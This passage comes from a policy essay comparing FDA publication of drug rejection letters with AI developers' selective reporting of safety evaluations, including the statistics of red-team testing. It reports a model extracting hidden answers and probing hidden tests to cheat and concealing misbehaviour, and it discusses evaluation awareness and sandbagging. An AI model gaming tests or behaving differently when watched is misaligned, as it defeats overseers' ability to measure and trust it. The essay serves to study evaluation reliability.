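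By contrast, *FDA releases denial letters for unapproved drugs, a step toward transparency*, from CSPI, a consumer group that Lurie now leads, reports that 87% of the complete set of 61 letters identified important deficiencies in safety, efficacy or both. The two figures do not contradict each other, because one letter can give several reasons and the Lurie study covered only drugs with new active ingredients. But the Jefferies figure can't be generalized to all FDA refusals.

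An AI developer would create a similar archive if it published failed reviews only for models that it later repaired and released. Developers would accept this kind of record most readily, because each entry would end with a success. Other developers would learn something about repairs from it, but almost nothing about which dangers had proved impossible to fix.

### The dispute over confidentiality

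On 20 April 2026 an unnamed drug company, acting through the law firm Covington & Burling, challenged the policy with a citizen petition, a formal request for an agency to change what it does, rather than a lawsuit. Its main demand was that the FDA warn a company before publishing its letter and give it 10 days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*.

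On *Complete Response Letters*, the page that hosts the database, the FDA cites the Freedom of Information Act, the federal drug statute and its own disclosure regulations as its authority to publish the letters. Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced the policy, argued that a company owns its proprietary information but not the thinking of the FDA's reviewers. On this view, the agency can publish its own reasoning after removing the company's secrets.

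Jungman's objection applies even to a perfectly redacted letter, because FDA regulations treat the existence of an application as confidential and publishing the letter could reveal it. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that the policy also violates the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, note that the FDA changed its long-standing position without a formal notice or a request for public comment.

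The petitioner also thought that the FDA had redacted too little, and complained that the letter to one company, Immedica Pharma, gave competitors "a roadmap" to approval. But the FDA wants competitors to have much of this information. It defends publication partly because it can help other companies avoid dead ends and common mistakes. A sentence that explains which trial would satisfy the agency helps a rival for the same reason it helps the field. Redacting enough to remove the commercial harm would also remove some of the benefit, so somebody has to decide how much of each to accept.

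In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the FDA asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose information about safety and efficacy deficiencies in the letters. Peter Dickos, one of the lawyers who had predicted litigation, took this as an acknowledgement that the agency sees a weakness in its current policy. That is plausible, but an agency confident of its case might still prefer a clear statute to years in court.

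The FDA also planned a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* gives October 2026 as the target for proposing it but warns that agencies often miss such dates by a long way.

The letters appeared irregularly. The FDA paused publication in April 2026, after the petition, but the government did not confirm the pause until July. Days later the agency posted 14 letters (Fierce Biotech, 2026), and a government spokesperson said it would keep publishing "appropriately redacted" ones. The agency repeated that commitment on 2 October in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency appeared to have paused publication again.

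Dickos could not tell whether the petition, Makary's departure from the agency, both or neither had caused the first pause. The FDA had created the policy by announcement, so it could suspend it without announcing the suspension. This is a practical problem for a public record as well as a legal one, because if no new letter appears for three months, a reader cannot tell whether the FDA has stopped publishing refusals or had none to publish.

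### What changed after publication

Companies seem to have become more open. Joe Thome and Ritu Baral, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen, both described this shift in April 2026. Their clearest example was Disc Medicine, which published its letter in February when it announced that the FDA had refused its drug for a rare disease. No company in the Lurie study had done that. But Baral called her view a personal feeling and had not seen a formal quantitative analysis, and one company's choice doesn't show what the typical company does.

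The clearest gain is that outsiders can now check some company statements. Baral recalled a company that kept telling investors it did not understand what the FDA wanted. When she obtained the FDA's letter and the minutes of its meetings with the company, she found that the agency had been clear and consistent.

Publication does not always settle such a dispute. After a refusal in July 2025, the chief executive of Replimune, a cancer drug company, said that the company and the FDA had agreed on the design of a confirmatory study. The agency replied in a second letter, in April 2026, that its advice had not changed since March 2021. That letter contains only the FDA's account, and the minutes that might show who is right remain private.

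Researchers could measure how publication affects company statements by repeating Lurie's method on newer letters. In 2015 this required access to FDA files, but now anyone can do it for any letter the agency publishes. The comparison would need care because the letters themselves may change. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant (not the economist whose warranty paper appears earlier), expects companies to write their applications differently, and the FDA its letters, once both know the public will read them.

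Suppose the FDA used to give 10 reasons and a company mentioned two of them. If cautious reviewers now give five reasons and the company still mentions two, the match rate doubles from 20% to 40%, even though the company has disclosed nothing more. Reviewers might instead write fuller explanations for a wider audience, which would lower the rate. Researchers would therefore have to examine how the letters had changed before crediting companies with greater honesty.

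Rachel Turow, a lawyer at Skadden, said in BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* that investors may have gained the most from the disclosures, and she questioned whether informing them was the FDA's job. She expected small companies to suffer more than large ones, because a firm with a single product may not survive if it loses investors' confidence.

Investors can also sue. Debevoise warns that they may use a published letter as evidence that a company misled them, and advises companies to assume that any letter they receive will become public. Companies may therefore write fuller press releases as much because they fear lawsuits as because the letters are published. An AI developer would feel less of this pressure if no shareholder or customer could sue it for an incomplete account.

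There is little evidence so far that companies repeat fewer mistakes. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, values the archive as a way for companies to learn from their peers. According to Turow, several former reviewers had felt they were giving the same advice to one applicant after another. These are good reasons to expect improvement, but drug development is slow and the archive is young. It is also awkward to use. BioSpace found that readers had to download a compressed folder and sort through the files, often one at a time.

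### The European alternative

*The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the European Union, has a legal duty to publish its reasons for rejecting a product. European patients and companies therefore do not have to rely on leaked or redacted letters. The EMA's reports are also easier to read than the FDA's complete response letters, because they summarise the assessment for outsiders, while the letters are written to a company that already knows the background.

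The EMA usually publishes something even if the company withdraws its application before a decision. If a regulator published only formal refusals, a company that expected to be refused could withdraw and avoid a public record. AI developers could avoid one far more easily, because a developer that sees poor early results can shelve a model before its own committee has decided anything.

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, Gabriela Lenarczyk and colleagues propose that the FDA move closer to the European system. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) summarises the proposals. The FDA would publish each letter by a set deadline after sending it and keep a log of updates. It would also add structured data about each letter and a short neutral summary, which would matter most when redaction has made the letter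 unreadable.

Companies would get a brief chance to propose redactions, but they would have to identify the page and line and explain why the material was a trade secret or confidential. The FDA would make the final decision, so companies would get the notice the petitioner demanded but not a veto. The FDA would still need staff to read every objection, and a staff shortage is what stopped it before. Lenarczyk thinks that deadlines and summaries are mainly a matter of workflow and resources, and that older letters for unapproved drugs would need more work. She suggests starting on those letters with a pilot limited to the most prominent applications.

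A deadline for posting each letter, say 30 days, would have helped during the pauses of 2026 because outsiders could have seen when the FDA missed it. They would still have needed to know that a letter existed, either from the company or from a list of the agency's decisions.

### Clinical trial registries

Clinical trials offer a second test. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared what companies submitted to the FDA on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what later appeared in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had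 judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

The pattern went beyond antidepressants. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a 2008 commentary, describes work by Lisa Bero and colleagues on 33 new drug applications that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. A quarter of the trials were unpublished, and most of those had unfavourable results. Articles on the published trials left out a quarter of the main outcomes. When an article differed from the FDA's file, the difference nearly always favoured the company's drug.

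Both studies used FDA records to show which trials had taken place, and those records were available because the drugs had been approved. Herder (2018), in *Reviving the FDA's Authority*, notes that even the transparency initiatives of the following decade covered only approved drugs. Researchers outside the agency could therefore measure selective reporting for approved drugs but not for unapproved ones, where companies may have had more to hide.

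Researchers list a trial in a public registry, ideally before it starts, and are supposed to add the results later. If they do not, others can see from the entry that the results are missing. The registry works like the register of AI reviews in the economic example.

Registering a trial does not guarantee that its results will be posted. For *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials*, Sharma, Mukherjee and Lynch (2026) searched the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov in January 2026 for trials of antibody drugs that admitted children. Fewer than a third of the 1,863 trials they found had posted results. A legal compliance rate would need to count only the trials whose results were legally due, and this sample also includes trials that were still recruiting, trials that researchers withdrew before enrolling anyone, and 276 observational studies.

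Even so, the researchers could see from the registry that results were missing, which they could not have learned from journals alone. They could also tell which trials had been suspended and which had ended for good. For trials that ended early, they looked up the stated reason, which was most often trouble recruiting or keeping patients. They had to mark some reasons as unknown because the sponsor gave none or gave a vague one. The registry's classification of funders also contained 26 errors or inconsistencies, including a category called "network" that its glossary did not define.

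These comparisons depend on trials that usually define their main outcome in advance and measure it in a known number of patients. AI evaluations often lack that structure, so a missing evaluation would be harder to recognise than a missing trial.

### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA already reviews some AI products, such as software used to look for tumours in scans, and it reviews most of them as medical devices. Its database of refusal letters covers only drugs and biological products, so it leaves these devices out. The FDA also publishes a list of AI-enabled devices with links to summaries of its reviews, but only for devices it has authorised for sale. A hospital choosing between two authorised products cannot learn from the list whether the FDA turned down an earlier version of either one, or how many competing products failed.

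## How AI evaluations differ from the trials drug regulators review

A drug company sets a trial's goal before the results come in, so when the FDA refuses a drug because the trial missed its goal, both the company and the agency know what the goal was. When a developer refuses to release an AI model based on evaluations, outsiders often cannot tell what result would have counted as a pass. This limits what a reader can learn from a published pass or failure.

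### A trial and an evaluation, point by point

A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then checks for toxicity in healthy volunteers, and then studies safety and efficacy in patients. The regulator relies most on the pivotal trial, a large, late study. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask in *An FDA for AI?* whether AI could fit the same system, and the drug column of this table mostly follows their account.

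| | Pivotal drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One molecule, which stays the same after the trial | A checkpoint with its instructions, tools and safeguards, all of which can change after the test |
| Comparison group | Patients who get a placebo or another treatment | An earlier model, a fixed score, or nothing |
| Sample | Separate patients | Prompts or tasks, many of them variants of one another |
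| Endpoint (the outcome that decides the result) | A defined change in health, or a measurement that stands in for one | A test score, a count of harmful answers, or an expert's judgement |
| Plan | Set before the trial, and known to the regulator | Up to the developer, which may revise it |
| Who runs it | The company, with the regulator watching | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
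| Reaction to the test | Patients may react, but the drug cannot | The model may recognise that it is in a test |

Drug companies and AI developers both test their own products, but an AI developer can run an evaluation that nobody outside the company hears about. A drug company needs clearance from the FDA before it gives an unapproved drug to patients, so the agency knows that the trial exists. Hospitals and outside statisticians also know about the trial because they take part in it.

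An AI model is not a fixed product, and this may be the hardest difference to remove. Carpenter and Ezell point out that extra training, or new software built around a model, can change its risks, and that companies that build on the model can make those changes themselves. Test results can therefore go out of date quickly, as with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The US government restricted access to it in June 2026, and Anthropic brought it back in July. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the July version had new safeguards that limited its abilities and more often passed requests to a weaker model. An evaluation of the June version would overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the July version, and could not show whether the new safeguards worked.

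Comparing two models also takes more data than developers usually collect. If a new model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time and the old one did so 1% of the time, testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This calculation comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

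### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model picks up signs that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Patients in a drug trial can also behave differently, so researchers hide who got the real drug, but the drug itself acts the same way whether or not anyone is observing it.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed "substantial situational awareness", including reasoning about the evaluation itself, though this does not prove the model changed its behaviour as a result. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that training could teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

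A test can be misleading even if the model only sometimes recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 ordinary requests, but recognises nine out of ten test prompts and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in only one of every 1,000 test prompts, so it has a 59% chance of getting through 520 of them without a fault. If it never recognised a test, the chance would be 0.5%. If it always did, no number of test prompts would reveal the fault.

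A public record that showed fewer failures each year could mean that models were getting safer or that they were getting better at passing tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this and shared it. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think a conventional test before release can settle whether they had, because the testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

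### How hard the testers try

A drug's effect depends on the dose, which the trial fixes. An AI model's behavior in a test depends on how the testers elicit it, so two teams can test the same model and correctly report different failure rates.

Kaur argues that a high success rate in breaking models does not make a test good. If a team of experts can break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail to break an acceptable model as a dangerous one. If a second team breaks 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of acceptable ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail to break an acceptable model. A report that gave only the 90% figure would make the two teams look equally good.

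To measure the 90%, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability. They run their procedure on it and see how often the procedure reveals that ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test is weak. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, because a procedure that works on the control may not work on a model that recognises it is being tested.

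An expert who tests a model with 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the attempts depend on one another. A developer that reported them as 100 clean trials would be exaggerating its evidence. A second trial would require somebody else to start from the beginning.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 harmful requests, the number in a public test set called AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. The model's true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.57%, or about one in 174, the model would have a 5% chance of getting through all 520. That makes 0.57% the upper limit at 95% confidence:

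1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

Dividing three by the number of prompts gives nearly the same result. If users sent a million requests of the same kind, 5,700 harmful answers would be within this limit.

A clean run of this size is good evidence against common faults. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts in only one run out of 200, but one that fails 0.1% of the time would pass them all in 59% of runs. To bring that 59% below 5%, a developer needs about 3,000 prompts, and for a failure rate of 0.01% it needs about 30,000. The AI risks that worry people most, such as help with a biological weapon, may be rarer still, although Kaur notes that nobody has reliable figures for them.

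These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent trial. But people write test prompts from a limited number of templates, so a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. If prompts come in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25, the figure falls to 153.

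Developers do not always report enough to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which said that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of bad responses, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

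The test prompts also need to resemble what people will ask. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because most users are not trying to cause harm. The right comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

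### When one failure outweighs a clean run

An outsider usually has a narrower question than whether a model is perfectly safe, such as whether to believe a developer's claim to have cut the model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. With 520 prompts, the chance of each outcome is as follows.

| Outcome | If the rate is 0.1% | If the rate is 0.05% | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 59% | 77% | The lower rate, by 1.3 to 1 |
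| Exactly one failure | 31% | 20% | The higher rate, by 1.5 to 1 |

Kaur expresses these ratios in bits, where one bit is enough evidence to double the odds. The clean run provides about 0.38 bits and the single failure about 0.63. Someone who started with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate to 44% after a clean run, or raise it to 61% after one failure. Neither result is strong evidence, but the failure shifts the estimate more.

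The order depends on how common the harm is. In the next table, the outsider uses 520 prompts to compare each rate with half that rate.

| Higher rate | Evidence from a clean run | Evidence from one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
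| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 0.996 bits for the higher rate |

At a rate of 1%, the expected number of failures is about five, so seeing none would be surprising, and seeing only one would also suggest a lower rate. At 0.001%, a clean run is almost certain whichever rate is true, so it provides almost no evidence. A failure is unlikely at either rate but twice as likely at the higher one, so it provides close to one bit of evidence.

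A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. If n is the number of prompts and p is the higher rate, a clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of about e^(np/2). One failure favours the higher rate by a factor of about 2 ÷ e^(np/2), because failures are twice as common at that rate but the clean results on the other prompts favour the lower one. The two factors are equal when np = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which with 520 prompts makes p about 0.13%. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence. With ten times as many prompts, the two would be equal at 0.013%.

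The lack of peer review matters less here than usual because the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and anyone can check it. The choice of rates matters more. Halving a rate is a modest claim, and a failure outweighs a clean run by more when the two sides' rates are further apart. If the developer claims a failure rate of 0.001% and the outsider fears 0.1%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the outsider by about 60 to 1, while a clean run favours the developer by only 1.7 to 1.

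A failure that other testers can reproduce is also evidence that the model can do the dangerous thing at all. If a procedure produces a false alarm once in 100 attempts, a reproduced failure favours the conclusion that the model can do it by 100 to 1. A clean run is only weak evidence that it can't, since a capable model would also produce clean runs most of the time. Kaur warns against comparing this figure with the evidence about rates, because whether a model can do something is a different question from how often it does.

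**When harms are rare, a developer that omits its failures therefore omits its most informative results.** The omission also makes the published results much less informative. Suppose a developer runs the 520-prompt test five times, with fresh prompts each time, and publishes one clean run. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of getting at least one clean run is 99%. At 0.05%, it is nearly 100%. The published run would therefore give readers almost no information, and it would mislead those who didn't know about the other attempts.

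A published failure can also mislead readers if they aren't told how many attempts it took. If the developer claimed a failure rate of 0.001%, one failure in 520 prompts is worrying, while one in a million would support the claim. A critic who publishes an alarming answer without that number leaves out the same information as a developer who publishes only clean runs.

### Three scores for one model

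Even when testers publish everything, the result can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it inserted code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

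| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. Under METR's usual rule, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. If cheating counted as success, the result would be far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the longest and most useful tasks.

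There is a reasonable argument for each rule. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, so a customer should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored instructions might care more that it found a way to get the answer. METR suspects that the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects how much a model cheats, so different instructions could have changed all three figures.

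METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still reached the sensible conclusion that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it relied on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the general trend in AI progress, not on the planned measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

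### A randomised trial with 153 novices

An evaluation can follow the rules of a clinical trial much more closely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) help beginners with the laboratory skills involved in making a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance for up to eight weeks.

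The researchers registered the main endpoint before the participants began, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. To succeed, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that its data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so the result does not show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

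Some of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main endpoint.

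Statistical significance also depended on the counting rule here. The difference in growing cells fell just short of significance when the researchers counted dropouts as failures, but was significant among people who had attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). Hong and colleagues reported both results and identified the main endpoint, so a reader can see that the choice of rule did not make a disappointing trial look successful.

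The trial also faced difficulties that set AI apart from drugs. The product changed twice. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in August 2025, and the researchers added one about six weeks into the trial and the other in its final week. Participants also varied widely in how much they got out of the AI. Some hardly used it, 40% never showed it an image, and many could not get accurate answers about assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the work had finished, but before they learned who had been in which group.

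Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were beginners, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the models date from mid-2025. A skilled user with a 2026 model might get much more help.

The trial may matter most for what it implies about cheaper tests. By then, leading models were beating experts on written biology tests, and developers and governments often treat such scores as a sign of danger. Drug regulators use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. Tumour shrinkage, used in place of survival, is a common example. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the real outcome. In this trial, high scores on written tests did not translate into a clear advantage in the laboratory, so a model that fails a review because of a high biology score may have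 failed only on the surrogate.

### The argument over drug-style approval

Some people would solve these problems by giving a regulator the power to demand better tests. Under approval regulation, a company must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes such a system for AI, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft designs.

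A developer would need permission to train a model above a certain size. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results. If the regulator refused the release, it could point to the requirement that the model had not met.

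Salvador thinks AI suits this approach because few companies can afford to train the most capable models and they all work in similar ways. A drug disaster in 1937 shows the risk of the alternative. An American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but it contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

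Requiring approval before sale also changes companies' incentive to test. The AI Now Institute (2024), in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, argues that drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they can't sell without approval, while a rich technology company can treat fines as a running cost. Carpenter and Ezell agree that companies test more when a regulator demands more evidence than they would want for themselves. This answers the economic objection that forced disclosure discourages testing, since a developer that skipped the tests couldn't sell its product, though it could still put little effort into them.

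Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that AI is ready. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and it happens often enough for them to measure. AI regulators would have to test for disasters that have never occurred. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none tested for a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator might also never learn that a model or a test existed. Even if it refused a model, somebody could steal and use it, whereas a refused drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone.

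The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Salvador lists the lack of reliable experiments and of a complete set of requirements among the main obstacles, and recommends urgent work on both. Carpenter and Ezell think the obstacles may shrink with experience. They note that American drug law began in 1906 without a general power to refuse new drugs and took most of a century to reach its present form. They also accept the main objection to waiting, that a bad enough disaster could leave no chance to learn from it.

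In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested releasing AI models only once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). The order that President Trump signed on 2 June made safety review voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. In July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, repeated that there would be no licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

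The Cato Institute thinks the government created a licensing system anyway. It points out that the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable without publishing a standard that the model failed to meet. Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that a formal process would at least give reasons and a chance to appeal. That concession supports publishing reasons for refusals, whether or not a regulator has the power to approve models.

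*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system for AI. In *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, an analyst told Sky News Arabia that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, whereas a model is out of date in six months. The analyst would make developers buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause. But *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that no insurer can compensate people for a catastrophe on the scale that developers themselves describe.

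The complaint about speed is a good argument against copying the drug timetable, but a weaker one against approval itself. A review can be short: the June order provides for government access of up to 30 days before a model goes to selected partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But 30 days limits what testers can learn, because they could run thousands of prompts in that time but not a trial like the one Hong and colleagues carried out.

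### What "failed" means without an agreed endpoint

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, supports in principle testing internal models before developers use them to build new ones, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. The answer currently varies by review. The June order uses a classified process to decide which models need attention. In late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that the exact review process was still unclear.

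Published definitions of severe harm also differ. Anthropic has circulated a draft law under which a judge could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. OpenAI's definition requires far greater damage, such as thousands of deaths, but the danger need not be imminent. A model that might help somebody kill 100 people next week could therefore be blocked under Anthropic's draft yet fall below OpenAI's definition, and one that might contribute to thousands of deaths at some unknown date could meet only OpenAI's.

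Reviewers can disagree even when they share a definition and the same data. Kaur shows that the amount of evidence a reviewer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one example, two reviewers start with even odds that a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A reviewer who thinks releasing the worse model would be ten times as bad as delaying the better one needs 458 prompts without a failure. A reviewer who thinks it would be 100 times as bad needs 915. After 600 prompts without a failure, the model has met only the first reviewer's standard, though neither reviewer has made an error.

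Whether a model passes can also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a policy failed any model with a time horizon longer than a 40-hour working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if METR counted cheating as failure, and fail if METR left the cheating out or counted it as success. The policy would not constrain a developer that could choose the rule after seeing the figures.

Pre-registration would prevent that. Kaur recommends that, before deciding whether to release a model, developers record which harms they will test for, how rare a failure they want to be able to detect, how they will choose the prompts and what result will decide the release. "Failed" would then mean that the model did not meet a rule the developer had recorded on a known date, though readers could still think the rule was a bad one.

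Some results would be neither passes nor failures. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was inconclusive, and the trial by Hong and colleagues was largely inconclusive too. A drug company with an inconclusive pivotal trial generally can't sell the drug, because it has to show that the drug is safe and effective. When a developer reviews its own model, nobody else has settled who must prove what, and the developer can decide that an inconclusive result is good enough.

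## Which AI safety results developers publish and which they leave out

A developer that judges whether its own results are good enough usually also decides whether to publish them. Several groups have measured how often developers publish results by reading the documents released with their models. These audits cannot count unpublished results, but they show how little information readers have. The statistics of selection show how misleading the published results can be.

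### 857 Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, the firm could match published safety results to 31 of the models (3.6%). Results for only nine models (1.1% of the total) were available by launch, and results for the other 22 came out later.

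Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, recorded each one's release date and licence, and searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety disclosures. They counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about something specific, such as harmful output, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They did not count statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models, but a reader cannot connect that statement to a result for any one model.

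The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. That leaves 13, which presumably came with statements too vague to count.

A missing result does not prove that the developer ran no test. Baptista notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the report assesses what companies publish, and that they may have tested their models in private. As in Dye's model, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that publishes no result has a bad one or none at all.

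The 3.6% also depends on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis did not credit a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship and released it with nine smaller models would score 10%, while a company that released the same flagship alone would score 100%. The rule is reasonable, since a smaller model may behave differently, but it penalises companies that release many models. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety.

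SemiAnalysis also said that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. This finding does not depend on how smaller versions are counted, because a single flagship model with such tests would have disproved it.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but that does not show what share of all their releases came with a safety result.

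### Grades for American developers

Much of the evidence on American developers consists of grades. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). In 2025, IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

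Exame advises caution about the 18-point fall in the average, because the 2025 edition added new questions and assessed some companies for the first time. Without xAI, one of the new companies, the average would have been about 42, so xAI accounts for roughly two of the 18 points. The other new companies and the new questions may account for more, and companies may also have become more secretive.

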